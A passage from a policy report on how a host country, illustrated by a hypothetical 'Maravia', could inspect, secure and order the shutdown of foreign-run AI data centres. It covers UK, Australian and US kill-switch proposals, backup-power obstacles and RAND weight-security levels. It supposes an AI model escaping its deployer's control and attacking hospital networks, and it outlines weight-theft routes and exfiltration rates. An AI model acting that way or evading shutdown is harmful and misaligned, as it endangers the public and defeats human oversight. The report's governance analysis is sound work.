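Both sides may find it easier to accept a third-party auditor, who examines the site under a confidentiality agreement and gives the government only the findings. But if the operator chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Britain's proposed rules on risky suppliers would partly address this. A company that needed expert help to follow a direction would have to get a minister's written approval for the expert, according to the UK Parliament list, and the minister could rely on names published by the intelligence agency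 GCHQ. A foreign operator might doubt the independence of an expert from an intelligence agency's list. A panel of auditors approved by both the host and the operators would be a better compromise.

The host can also limit each inspection to a stated purpose. During a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a site to cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and log off computers. The site may also let inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter. Maravia could easily adapt these rules. An inspector counting chips doesn't need to see a screen, and one checking for a large training run may need only hourly power totals, provided a month later. The law could bar inspectors from copying model weights, forbid the government to pass their findings to local competitors or tax officials, and make misuse a crime.

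Narrow access lets a dishonest operator hide things behind the covers. The usual solution is to start with the least intrusive check and allow a deeper one only if the first leaves something unexplained. If the meter at the port shows 14 megawatts that nobody can explain, the inspector has grounds to ask for the network logs. If those show a tenant the provider never declared, she has grounds to ask a court for access to the tenant's machines.

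## Can a host order a data centre to shut down?

A host can order a shutdown if it has passed a law giving it that power. Australia already has a law that would probably cover an AI emergency. Britain's government rejected a more specific power in September 2026. Carrying out the order is harder, because the people who can stop a single AI model may work in another country, and a data centre can run for days after the grid company disconnects it.

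### What would stop, and for whom

Suppose Maravian officials have good evidence that an AI model at the port is breaking into hospital networks. The site has 40,000 chips. The Japanese tenant rents 10,000 of them and runs the model on 2,000.

| What stops | Who can do it | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The tenant that developed it, or the cloud provider if it knows which machines run it | The model's users |
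| The tenant | The cloud provider, by suspending the account | Everyone who uses any of the tenant's products |
| The building | The facility operator | Every tenant and all their customers |
| The grid supply | The grid company | The same people, but only once the backup power runs out |

Shutting down the model would turn off a twentieth of the chips, and shutting down everything the tenant runs would turn off a quarter. Shutting down the whole building would turn off all of them, perhaps including machines used by the hospitals Maravia was trying to protect.

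The developer can act most precisely, but it has to find every machine involved. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they have no single off switch. OpenAI told Axios that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If those work, a developer may stop its model before the host country hears about the problem.

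The harm from a shutdown also depends on what the machines are doing. Large training runs stop often, and developers save their progress so that they can resume. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, about one every three hours. If the Japanese tenant pays $3 per chip-hour, an order to pause a training run on all 10,000 chips for a day would waste about $720,000 in rent, a modest sum for a company training a leading model. Switching off a model that a hospital uses to read scans could do far more harm in an hour.

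Officials could also have the operator cut the site's network links and leave the machines on. This would stop an attack on outside systems and preserve evidence in the machines' memory, which a power cut would erase. But it would disconnect the other tenants' customers too, unless the operator could isolate the Japanese tenant's machines.

### Britain's amendment NC12

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add a last-resort shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would have let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in one. Eleven other MPs signed the amendment, including two Conservatives, and ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed it.

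The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something had compromised the security or operation of a computer system that the Bill protects.
2. An AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused or contributed to this, whether or not a person was directing it.
3. The compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

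This high bar makes sense for a power that could switch off a whole building, but the clause also applied it to stopping a single AI system, which would usually disrupt other users much less. The clause also required a compromise to have already happened, so a minister who learned of a planned attack a day in advance could not have used the power.

The definition of "used or deployed" left a larger gap, because it covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. A model still in training would normally be available to neither. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the amendment would help if somebody was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. As worded, it probably would not have helped until the developer released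 the system. A foreign tenant that used British machines to serve only customers abroad could also have escaped it. A host that wants to cover such tenants should base the test on where the machines are, not on who uses the model.

#### What operators would have had to do

The regulations would have had to impose four duties on operators of data centres used for AI, including for training. Operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, give the Secretary of State a secure channel for sending one, and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they could not have restarted until they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

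These duties are the most useful part of NC12, because an operator that has never practised a shutdown is likely to do it slowly or damage something. The clause left details to regulations, so it did not specify how quickly an operator had to act or whether its equipment had to control backup generators.

An operator that failed in any of these duties would have committed an offence, but the clause did not expressly make it an offence to disobey the shutdown order. The regulations could probably have fixed this by making it one of the operator's duties to obey the order.

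If the Secretary of State reasonably believed that an operator was committing the offence, or might be about to, the regulations could have let officials close the premises, turn off the systems or take any other action necessary to control the risk. Officials would not have had to give advance warning, but they would have had to explain their action in writing as soon as reasonably practicable and tell the operator that it could apply to the High Court.

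#### Checks on the minister

The High Court could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, added new ones or ordered compensation. But NC12 gave companies the right to go to the court only when officials stepped in to enforce the rules. A company that obeyed the original order would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which English courts seldom award damages. Companies that cooperated would therefore have found it harder to get compensation than those that resisted, which is the wrong way round. A foreign operator may also have a separate claim to compensation under an investment treaty.

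Within seven days of an order, the Secretary of State would have had to give Parliament a report with reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Seven days would have given the minister time to establish the basic facts, while preventing them from keeping a site shut down for months without telling Parliament.

NC12 would also have required the government to publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could use their own powers to support shutdowns. A council might then have asked about shutdown equipment before approving a new building, although any condition it imposed would still have had to be relevant to planning.

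Hansard records that MPs considered NC12 with other new clauses on 16 June 2026. The Bill went to the House of Lords without it.

### The government's refusal

In late summer, members of the Lords took up the idea of a kill switch for powerful AI systems, which they wanted as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). For a few days it seemed they might get something similar. On 4 September, ministers were reported to be exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

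A week later the Cabinet Office rejected the shutdown power, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a switch would do little to protect people in Britain, because superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm them.

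Miotti had argued the opposite in the spring, before the refusal. He said that a country is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot shut down a threat to national security on its own soil. He also had in mind a more practical case, in which someone uses British data centres for cyberattacks.

The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. The government is right that closing the British sites won't stop a popular model that runs in a dozen countries, and the developer's software may send British users' requests to Ireland. But blocking access to a model is different from switching off the machines it runs on. If a company runs its own modified model in one rented hall in Britain, and that model is attacking hospitals, a shutdown would stop the attack at its source, and the existence of similar models abroad would be no reason to leave that one running.

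The government's argument would also defeat many other laws if applied consistently. Britain inspects its own chemical plants even though accidents can happen in France. A shutdown power can be worth having without dealing with every dangerous AI system, but it has to work often enough to justify the equipment, the exercises and the risk that a minister misuses it.

In October, Narayan announced that the government was instead drawing up plans to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute. The Bill also contains a general power to give directions to regulated companies. Amendments that the government tabled in the Lords describe the power as applying "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". A minister might be able to use it to order a shutdown. But a general power does not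 require operators to install a shutdown switch or practise using it, and a minister who learns this only during an emergency will have lost time.

### Getting the order carried out

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, is the most detailed study of the practical problem. It covers only US law and US sites. It concludes that if an AI system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly.

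They set out six escalating steps that people could take. The right-hand column of the table applies those steps to the port in Maravia.

| Step | Who acts | Where they are in the Maravian case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the problem | Developer or deployer | Tokyo |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect the system from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | Tokyo or London |
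| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Tokyo |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | At the port, with headquarters in Singapore |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the colocation operator | Mostly Maravia |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Maravia |

The US government can usually pressure the companies at every step, because the leading developers and cloud providers are American. Maravia needs help from Tokyo and London for the first three steps. It has direct authority only from the fourth step onwards, where the measures are blunter and affect more people. A host with a foreign operator therefore relies more on blunt measures, unless it has required someone at the site to be able to carry out the precise ones.

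#### Legal authority

Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In a catastrophe, governments might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In their example, a medium-sized company rents space in a colocation data centre and modifies a model licensed from a leading developer. The licence limits what the company may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the modified model or the machines. The developer therefore can't switch the model off, so officials must go to the company or the data centre.

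If neither cooperates, the researchers think a court order is the realistic route. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that American grid rules have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but perhaps too late.

Forcing network companies to act is also difficult, because officials may have to reach many private companies, and missing a single connection can defeat the purpose. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers to compel these companies as ill-suited, untested or both.

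The American legal conclusions don't establish what Maravian law allows. Maravia may also have an easier task, because it can write the power to order a shutdown into its licensing law before the site opens. If the state owns the grid company, the government has fewer businesses to persuade, though officials would still need a lawful basis for the order.

#### Location

A host can order a data centre to shut down only if it knows where the data centre is. Running a trained model takes far less compute than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the large campuses where developers train models. Britain's planned register of data centres would help, but a commercial site just below its 1-megawatt threshold could hold nearly 500 B200 chips without appearing on it.

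Stopping one tenant requires knowing which racks it is using, and in a cloud data centre this can change from hour to hour. The Singaporean company's electrical plans don't show this, so the British provider would have to be able to produce a current list at short notice from its software at the port.

#### Backup power

A data centre has batteries that take over immediately if the grid fails, and usually diesel generators that start within about a minute. These keep customers' services running during an outage, even if the government has caused it.

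Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. This has happened on a large scale in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. In July 2024, after a power line fault, data centres in Fairfax County all switched to their generators at once. In the summer of 2025, a substation fire in neighbouring Loudoun County left data centres on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, which cites the state's environmental regulator.

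If the port's generators have enough fuel for 48 hours at full load, the servers can run for two days after the grid company cuts the supply, or longer if a fuel lorry arrives. Some AI sites have their own gas turbines and could run indefinitely. Grid rules like Ireland's, which favour data centres that can generate their own electricity, make cutting the grid supply even less effective.

Sudden disconnection can also harm people outside the data centre. The 2024 fault in Virginia removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand in moments, which left power stations producing more than customers were using. Quartz (2026) reported that the grid operator and the local utility had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts. At 1,200 megawatts, the full Sines campus would be almost as large a load. An operator should therefore reduce its load in stages agreed with the grid company, and turn off the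 generators and batteries as part of the same procedure.

#### Deciding and doing

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to do it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, think that even the decision is unsettled, because lawmakers have not made clear who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. NC12 did better than this criticism suggests, since it named the person who decides and required equipment and exercises, but it had no specific provisions on generators, deadlines or local staff.

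### Australia's power to step in

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, which also requires operators to report incidents, has included emergency powers over cyber incidents since December 2021. The home affairs minister can authorise their use when a cyber incident affects a critical infrastructure asset, such as an electricity network, and creates a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defence or national security. The incident can be under way, over or imminent. The minister must also be satisfied that no other regulatory system offers a practical and effective response.

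The government can then order a company to hand over information, or direct it to take or stop a specific action. This wording would cover a direction to suspend a tenant or turn off a server hall. Before authorising such a direction, the minister must conclude that the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself, and that the direction is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. The minister must also consult the company first, unless the delay would defeat the direction's purpose.

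If a direction would not work, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to intervene. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree. The agency's staff can access the computers, change or delete data and software, and disconnect or remove machines. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days, though the minister can issue another.

| | NC12 | Australia |
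|---|---|---|
| Written for | AI emergencies | Any serious cyber incident; directions also cover other hazards |
| Can the government act before harm occurs? | Only after a computer system has been compromised | Yes, if an incident is imminent |
| Whose agreement is needed to step in | Secretary of State | Home affairs minister, defence minister and prime minister |
| Time limit | None in the clause | 20 days for each authorisation |
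| Equipment and exercises for shutdown | Required | No specific requirement for AI shutdown |
| Status | Rejected | In force |

The Australian power may cover more sites than the reporting duty does, because the minister can also authorise directions for other assets in the data storage and processing sector if the incident affects a critical asset. If a model running in a data centre that served only foreign developers attacked the electricity network, the government could probably issue directions to the data centre's operator.

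Ignoring a direction carries a penalty of up to two years in prison or a fine of up to about A$40,000, and the maximum fine for a company is five times higher. A large operator could easily afford the fine, so the threat of prison for individuals and of direct intervention matters more. Australia does not appear to have publicly used these powers to shut down a data centre, so it is unclear how quickly its agencies could do so. The agency would also be working with machines it didn't build, and the engineers who understand a foreign operator's control software might be thousands of kilometres away.

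### American proposals

In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and another member of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the federal government shut down rogue AI models in an emergency (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). The company responsible for the model would disable or slow down the processes that keep it running, according to the German broadcaster DW. Lieu's office also describes a proposal for reporting incidents to a federal department within seven days, after which the department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones.

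Giving the order to the developer suits the United States, where the leading developers have their headquarters. It would suit Maravia less well, since it has little leverage over a developer in Japan.

Some critics think the switch itself would be dangerous, as in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). If a government could turn off every data centre remotely, anybody who broke into its system could do the same, and cause the national outage that the power was meant to prevent. A host can reduce this risk by sending the order over a secure channel to a person at the site, who checks that it is genuine and carries it out by hand. This takes a few minutes longer, but a hacker would have to deceive somebody at each site.

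California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down fully. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to verify customers who bought enough compute to train such a model, and be able to promptly shut down those customers' resources.

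The provision on clusters is a better model for a host than the federal bill, because it puts the duty on the company that controls the machines and lets that company stop one customer at a time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. SB 53, the narrower law California passed a year later, does not require a shutdown capability.

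### A workable shutdown condition

Maravia could put the following rules in its licensing law and repeat the operators' duties in each licence. The deadlines are illustrative, and exercises would show whether companies could meet them.

1. The minister may give a shutdown order on reasonable grounds to believe that computing at the site is causing serious harm to life, essential services or national security, or is about to. The harm may be in Maravia or abroad, and the model may be in public use or still in training.
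2. The order must use the narrowest measure likely to work in time. The choices are to stop one model, suspend one tenant, cut network links, turn off all the computers, or cut all electricity, including generators and batteries. Before choosing a measure that affects other tenants, the minister must consider the harm the outage would do to them.
3. The order binds the facility operator, the cloud provider and any tenant with its own servers. Their contracts must allow them to obey it, and a company that obeys in good faith is not liable to its customers for the interruption.
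4. The facility operator and the cloud provider must each have somebody in Maravia, on call at all hours, who can carry out an order without permission from headquarters. That person must have the necessary passwords, keys and training.
5. The companies must keep a current record of which machines and electrical circuits each tenant uses. The record must identify the tenants that support hospitals, banks and other essential services, and explain how those services would continue during a shutdown.
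6. The provider must be able to suspend a tenant within one hour, and the operator must be able to turn off the building within four, in stages agreed with the grid company.
7. The companies must practise twice a year while an inspector watches. One exercise must include turning off the generators for part of the site.
8. If a company refuses or fails to act, officials may enter and carry out the order with engineers whom the state has already trained on that site.
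9. An order expires after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. A company may ask the court to cancel it sooner, and any affected company may claim compensation if the minister lacked reasonable grounds, whether or not it obeyed.
10. Before the affected systems restart, the responsible company must report the cause and what it has changed. The regulator then has five days to object. Tenants that had nothing to do with the incident may restart as soon as it is safe.
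11. The minister must report to parliament within seven days, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker.
12. Disobeying an order is an offence and a ground for revoking the licence. Failing to prepare for one is a separate offence.

Foreign operators will probably object most to having a local employee who can act without headquarters. Cloud companies limit what any one person can switch off, because an error or a bribe could cause an outage. Maravia could accept a rule that two people must act together, provided both are in the country. If the only people with the passwords are in London, Maravia can still shut down the whole building, but it cannot stop a single tenant without their help.

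## Which security standards can a host require?

A host can write any published standard into a licence, and many large operators are already certified to one or two. The common standards cover locks, guards, backup power and staff passwords well, but contain almost nothing about who the tenants are or whether anybody can switch the site off on order. RAND's security levels (SL1 to SL5) deal directly with the theft of model weights, but no scheme yet appears to exist for certifying a site against them.

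### Why cite a standard?

Maravia's ministry could write its own rules on encryption, door locks and background checks, but it would need specialists to draft them and keep them up to date. If it cites a standard, the body that publishes the standard does most of the drafting and updating.

Operators also find a familiar standard easier to accept. BDO's *Data Center Dangers* says a data centre without recognised audit reports may have to answer hundreds of client security questionnaires a year, though BDO, an accounting firm, has an interest in selling audits. Euro Security's *ISO 27001 certification for data centres* adds that buyers in critical infrastructure increasingly demand a certificate and may reject a bid at the first stage without one. The Singaporean company at Maravia's port may therefore only need to send the ministry a copy of a certificate it already has.

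The licence has to identify the right edition of a standard. A new edition of ISO/IEC 27001 came out in 2022, and certificates for the 2013 edition expired by the end of October 2025. A licence that named the old edition would now require a certificate that operators can no longer get. Specifying "the current edition" avoids this, but it lets a private body abroad change an operator's legal duties, which some constitutions forbid. Maravia's regulator could instead approve each new edition by public notice.

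### How certification works

To get an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the Singaporean company first writes a *scope statement*, which lists the sites, services and departments the certificate will cover. It then assesses its risks and explains which of the standard's 93 controls it applies and why it has left any out.

Next the company hires a certification body, usually a private auditing firm. A national accreditation body checks that these auditors are competent. The auditors read the company's documents, then visit to interview staff and check a sample of records, such as visitor logs and records of who approved each person's access. The company must correct any serious failing before it gets the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year and a full one before renewal.

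A SOC 2 audit produces a report instead of a certificate, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the company's controls were well designed on one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A Type II report lists the tests that failed. It might record that the access cards of three out of 40 former employees still worked for a week after they left, which would be more useful to Maravia than a pass. These reports are usually confidential, so the licence should require the company to give the regulator the full text.

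### What the common standards test

An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor checks that the company has a sound process for finding and treating risks, but the company decides how much risk to accept. It could reasonably decide that guards with torches are enough, even if Maravia is worried about foreign spies. A SOC 2 auditor likewise tests controls that the company has chosen and described. A SOC 2 report must cover security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy.

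The European standard EN 50600 and its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 22237, cover a data centre's building, power, cooling, cabling and physical security. The owner chooses an availability class for the site and a protection class for each area, so a server hall can have stronger barriers than a loading bay. TIA-942, an American standard for facility design, has four ratings. A site with the highest rating should keep running through any single equipment failure. The standard's publisher, TIA, is preparing an addendum for AI sites.

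NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An organisation starts from a low, moderate or high baseline and sets the details that the controls leave open, such as how often to review access rights. There is no general certificate for compliance, although US agencies use the catalogue to authorise cloud services.

The table shows what each standard could help to prove about the conditions in earlier sections.

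| Standard | Customer verification | Incident reporting | Inspection | Shutdown on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | No | Partly: a procedure for handling incidents and contacting authorities | Partly: equipment inventories and access logs | No |
| SOC 2 | No | Partly: whether staff followed the procedure (Type II) | Partly: the auditor's own test results | No |
| EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 | No | No | Partly: entry controls and power metering | No |
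| TIA-942 | No | No | Partly: layout and electrical design | No |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Partly: identity checks on individual users, but not on a customer's owners | Partly: a duty to report to authorities that the organisation names | Partly: inventories, logs and visitor records | Partly: an emergency power switch |

The emergency switch in SP 800-53 is meant to protect people and equipment, for example in a fire, and the control does not require an operator to use it when a minister asks. The facility standards work against easy shutdown by giving higher ratings to sites that are harder to interrupt, such as those with duplicate power paths.

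A building can also meet a facility standard and still leak data. *AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025) describes the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which Chinese companies built. According to Le Monde, technicians noticed in 2017 that the servers were unusually busy between midnight and 2 a.m., and investigators found that they were sending data to Shanghai. China denied spying. An auditor rating the building's power and cooling would have had no reason to check its network traffic.

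#### The gaps for AI

The most detailed comparison, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), tested the common information security standards against a site where one company trains frontier models. It found that the standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls still apply.

The standards don't treat model weights or checkpoints as a distinct kind of asset, even though each checkpoint that developers save during training is a portable copy of the model. Another gap concerns the small controller on each server that lets an administrator restart it remotely. An attacker who took over the network linking these controllers could spread from one server to the whole cluster. Ordinary monitoring tools are also poorly suited to AI clusters. They mostly inspect traffic entering and leaving a building, but most of the traffic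 in an AI cluster passes between chips, at speeds the tools may not be able to handle.

### RAND's five levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. They defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand.

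| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded buildings, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights but makes copying them hard, several people's approval for sensitive steps, sweeps for hidden devices |
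| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, manned and digital guarding |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top secret material |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND stressed that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, if the British provider encrypts its main copy of the weights perfectly but an engineer keeps an unencrypted copy on an old server, a thief could steal that copy instead.

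The limit on outgoing data works because model weights are large. If the Japanese tenant's model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, a thief could copy it in 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the hardware let out only 1 megabit per second, copying it would take 185 days, and somebody would probably notice. A hall that only trains models might be able to operate within that limit. But serving a chatbot to 100,000 people at once, at about 200 characters per second each, takes 160 megabits per second, and a thief who used all of that capacity could copy the model in 28 hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits help enough to justify the trouble.

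The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state attackers. RAND said its lists were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A licence that simply required "SL4" would therefore leave the operator and the regulator to argue about what that meant.

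### Turning the levels into requirements

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started to fill that gap for the top level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, data centre companies and security specialists. Their first draft is an *overlay* on SP 800-53, meaning that it adds stricter instructions to existing controls. It covers only measures that take years to arrange, because the group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

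Under the draft, the protected network has no connection to any outside network. Staff keep the weights in inner enclaves, where only tested and signed software can run. The rooms have radio shielding, airlock-style double doors and normally no windows. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times and must escort anyone without that clearance.

Some of these rules would clash with Maravia's other conditions. A Maravian inspector would need an escort throughout and could not receive live readings over the internet. The draft calls for power conditioning so that spies can't learn about the computing from the electricity supply, which could also blur the power readings that help an inspector recognise a training run. The draft makes the operator's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, responsible for approving the site, but a host would want someone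 independent to do that.

Staff vetting is harder still. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough at SL5 and suggest that governments may have to help. At an American company's site in the United States, that would fairly clearly be the US government. At the port, Singapore, Britain, Japan and Maravia might all want to vet the technicians, and none would fully trust the others' checks. RAND also warned that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power to carry out operations at home.

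#### Guidance from governments

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres (ANSI, *White House Releases New AI Action Plan*, 2025). NIST published a first draft in response a year later. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes the main threats to the computing environment. A particular concern at a shared site like the port is that a tenant may be able to read traces of the previous tenant's data if a chip's memory has not been properly cleared. The draft leaves the building, power, cooling, staff and supply chain to separate work. It offers possible solutions but few requirements that an auditor could test, so Maravia could use it as a checklist but not yet as a licence condition.

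More specific standards are being developed. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on a standard for SL3 and on the SL5 overlay. Other governments have more general material. Britain's security agencies published guidance for data centre owners and users in 2022, and Germany's cybersecurity agency has a catalogue of cloud security criteria, C5, which private auditors use to assess providers. A host can likewise write its own requirements and use existing auditors to check them.

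### What level have operators reached?

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of a large AI data centre against RAND's levels, so the available assessments are expert judgements, mostly about AI companies as a whole. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put them broadly at SL3 with a few SL4 measures. A company can have most of the measures for a level and still fail at one of them. For example, the same source described an incident in April 2026 in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

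The highest security level is harder to reach. Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a determined top-tier state. Sabotage is a danger as well as theft. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described an attack, its details redacted, that could cost as little as $20,000 and put a $2 billion site out of action for six months to a year. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the American think tank IAPS, says that sites outside the West will be especially vulnerable.

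The measures each level requires also change as attackers improve. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it had fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A criminal group with a 2026 model may be able to do what only a state could do in 2024, so measures that once kept such a group out may no longer be enough. If Maravia copied RAND's 2024 list of SL3 measures into its licences, operators could keep complying while their protection fell. The regulator should review the list every year.

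### Where a certificate can mislead

Suppose the Singaporean company's certificate covers "facility operations in Halls 1 and 2", and the Japanese tenant's machines are in Hall 3. Both companies can truthfully say that they use a certified operator. The British provider might have a certificate too, but for its software team in London. Maravia can prevent these gaps by requiring the scope to include every hall, the servers, the network that manages them and any place where staff can reach them remotely. It should also compare the scope statement with the site plan, which takes an afternoon and no special expertise.

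Keeping audit evidence current is harder. Guo and Tomlinson point out that audits traditionally rely on snapshots, while an AI site changes constantly. They recommend automatic, real-time logging. A Type II report covers a period of months, but it still describes the past. The licence could require operators to tell the regulator within a few days if they lose a certificate, move a large tenant or make a major change to the network.

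Cost limits the security level a host can require. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 sites would need tens of billions of dollars, including the facilities themselves. He also explained that companies would underinvest even if they could afford more, because a company bears only part of the harm when somebody steals its model, and one that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't.

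Supporters of standards have reasonable answers to these objections. The Foundation for American Innovation would keep the existing standards and add overlays for AI, starting from the high baseline of SP 800-53. IAPS would start with current best practice and add protection against state attackers later. It also argues that security is easier and cheaper to build in than to add afterwards. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from a design exercise, records a security practitioner's similar view that adding controls to a general-purpose site "has limited upside".

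The top level, SL5, doesn't have to cover the whole site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that an SL5 facility could be built today with proven technology if it only ran finished models. It would use fixed software and devices that let data pass in only one direction. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them unsuitable for most other customers.

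Maravia could therefore require SL3 measures from any company that holds the weights of a leading model, and insist that new buildings leave room for shielding and isolated networks. For a higher level, it would probably have to offer something in return. Thiergart suggested that governments link cheaper power to a security level, and a host could write that condition into an incentive contract.

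### Can a small host rely on foreign auditors?

Maravia may have no one who has secured an AI cluster. This matters less for ordinary certificates, because accreditation bodies in different countries recognise each other's work. An official can check online that a certificate is real and that its issuer is accredited.

But an accredited audit can miss basic failings. The Dutch company DigiNotar issued digital credentials that websites, including the Dutch government's, used to prove their identity. It had passed audits against a European standard. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false credentials. Investigators found a weak administrator password and no antivirus software on the servers they examined. The Dutch government had to take over the company's operations.

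AI sites are harder still to audit. An auditor who knows office networks may never have examined a cluster of 40,000 chips, and few people outside government know how top state attackers work. Many who do have worked for an intelligence service, often that of the operator's home state or the supplier state. An American auditor might check a site carefully for Chinese equipment but have less reason to look for ways the US could gain access. Security terms in US export authorisations may bring American reviewers to the site anyway, but they would answer to the US government.

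Maravia can improve matters by changing whom the auditor works for. British financial regulators can order a bank to pay for a review by an outside expert whom the regulator approves or appoints. Maravia could do the same, choosing the expert from its jointly approved panel of inspection auditors and having the expert report directly to its regulator. It could share the panel with neighbouring hosts, along with two or three specialists to read the reports.

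Officials could judge a practical test more easily than a report. The Bank of England oversees exercises in which hired hackers attack a bank's live systems using the methods of real criminals and spies. At the port, the Japanese tenant could place a dummy file the size of its weights where it keeps the real ones, and a hired team could spend three months trying to take it. The regulator would not need to understand confidential computing to see whether the team got the file. A failed attempt would show only that this team, with this budget, could not find a weakness. The team's detailed notes would be useful to a thief, so they should stay with the operator, and the regulator should get the result and a list of repairs with deadlines.

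## What do data localisation laws show about enforcement?

A data localisation law requires companies to keep certain data, such as citizens' personal details or payment records, inside the country. Governments have imposed these laws on foreign digital companies for more than a decade, so the laws have a much longer enforcement record than any condition on AI data centres. Companies mostly complied when they would otherwise have lost business they wanted to keep. Small fines had little effect, even when courts imposed them year after year.

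### Four kinds of localisation law

| Type | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
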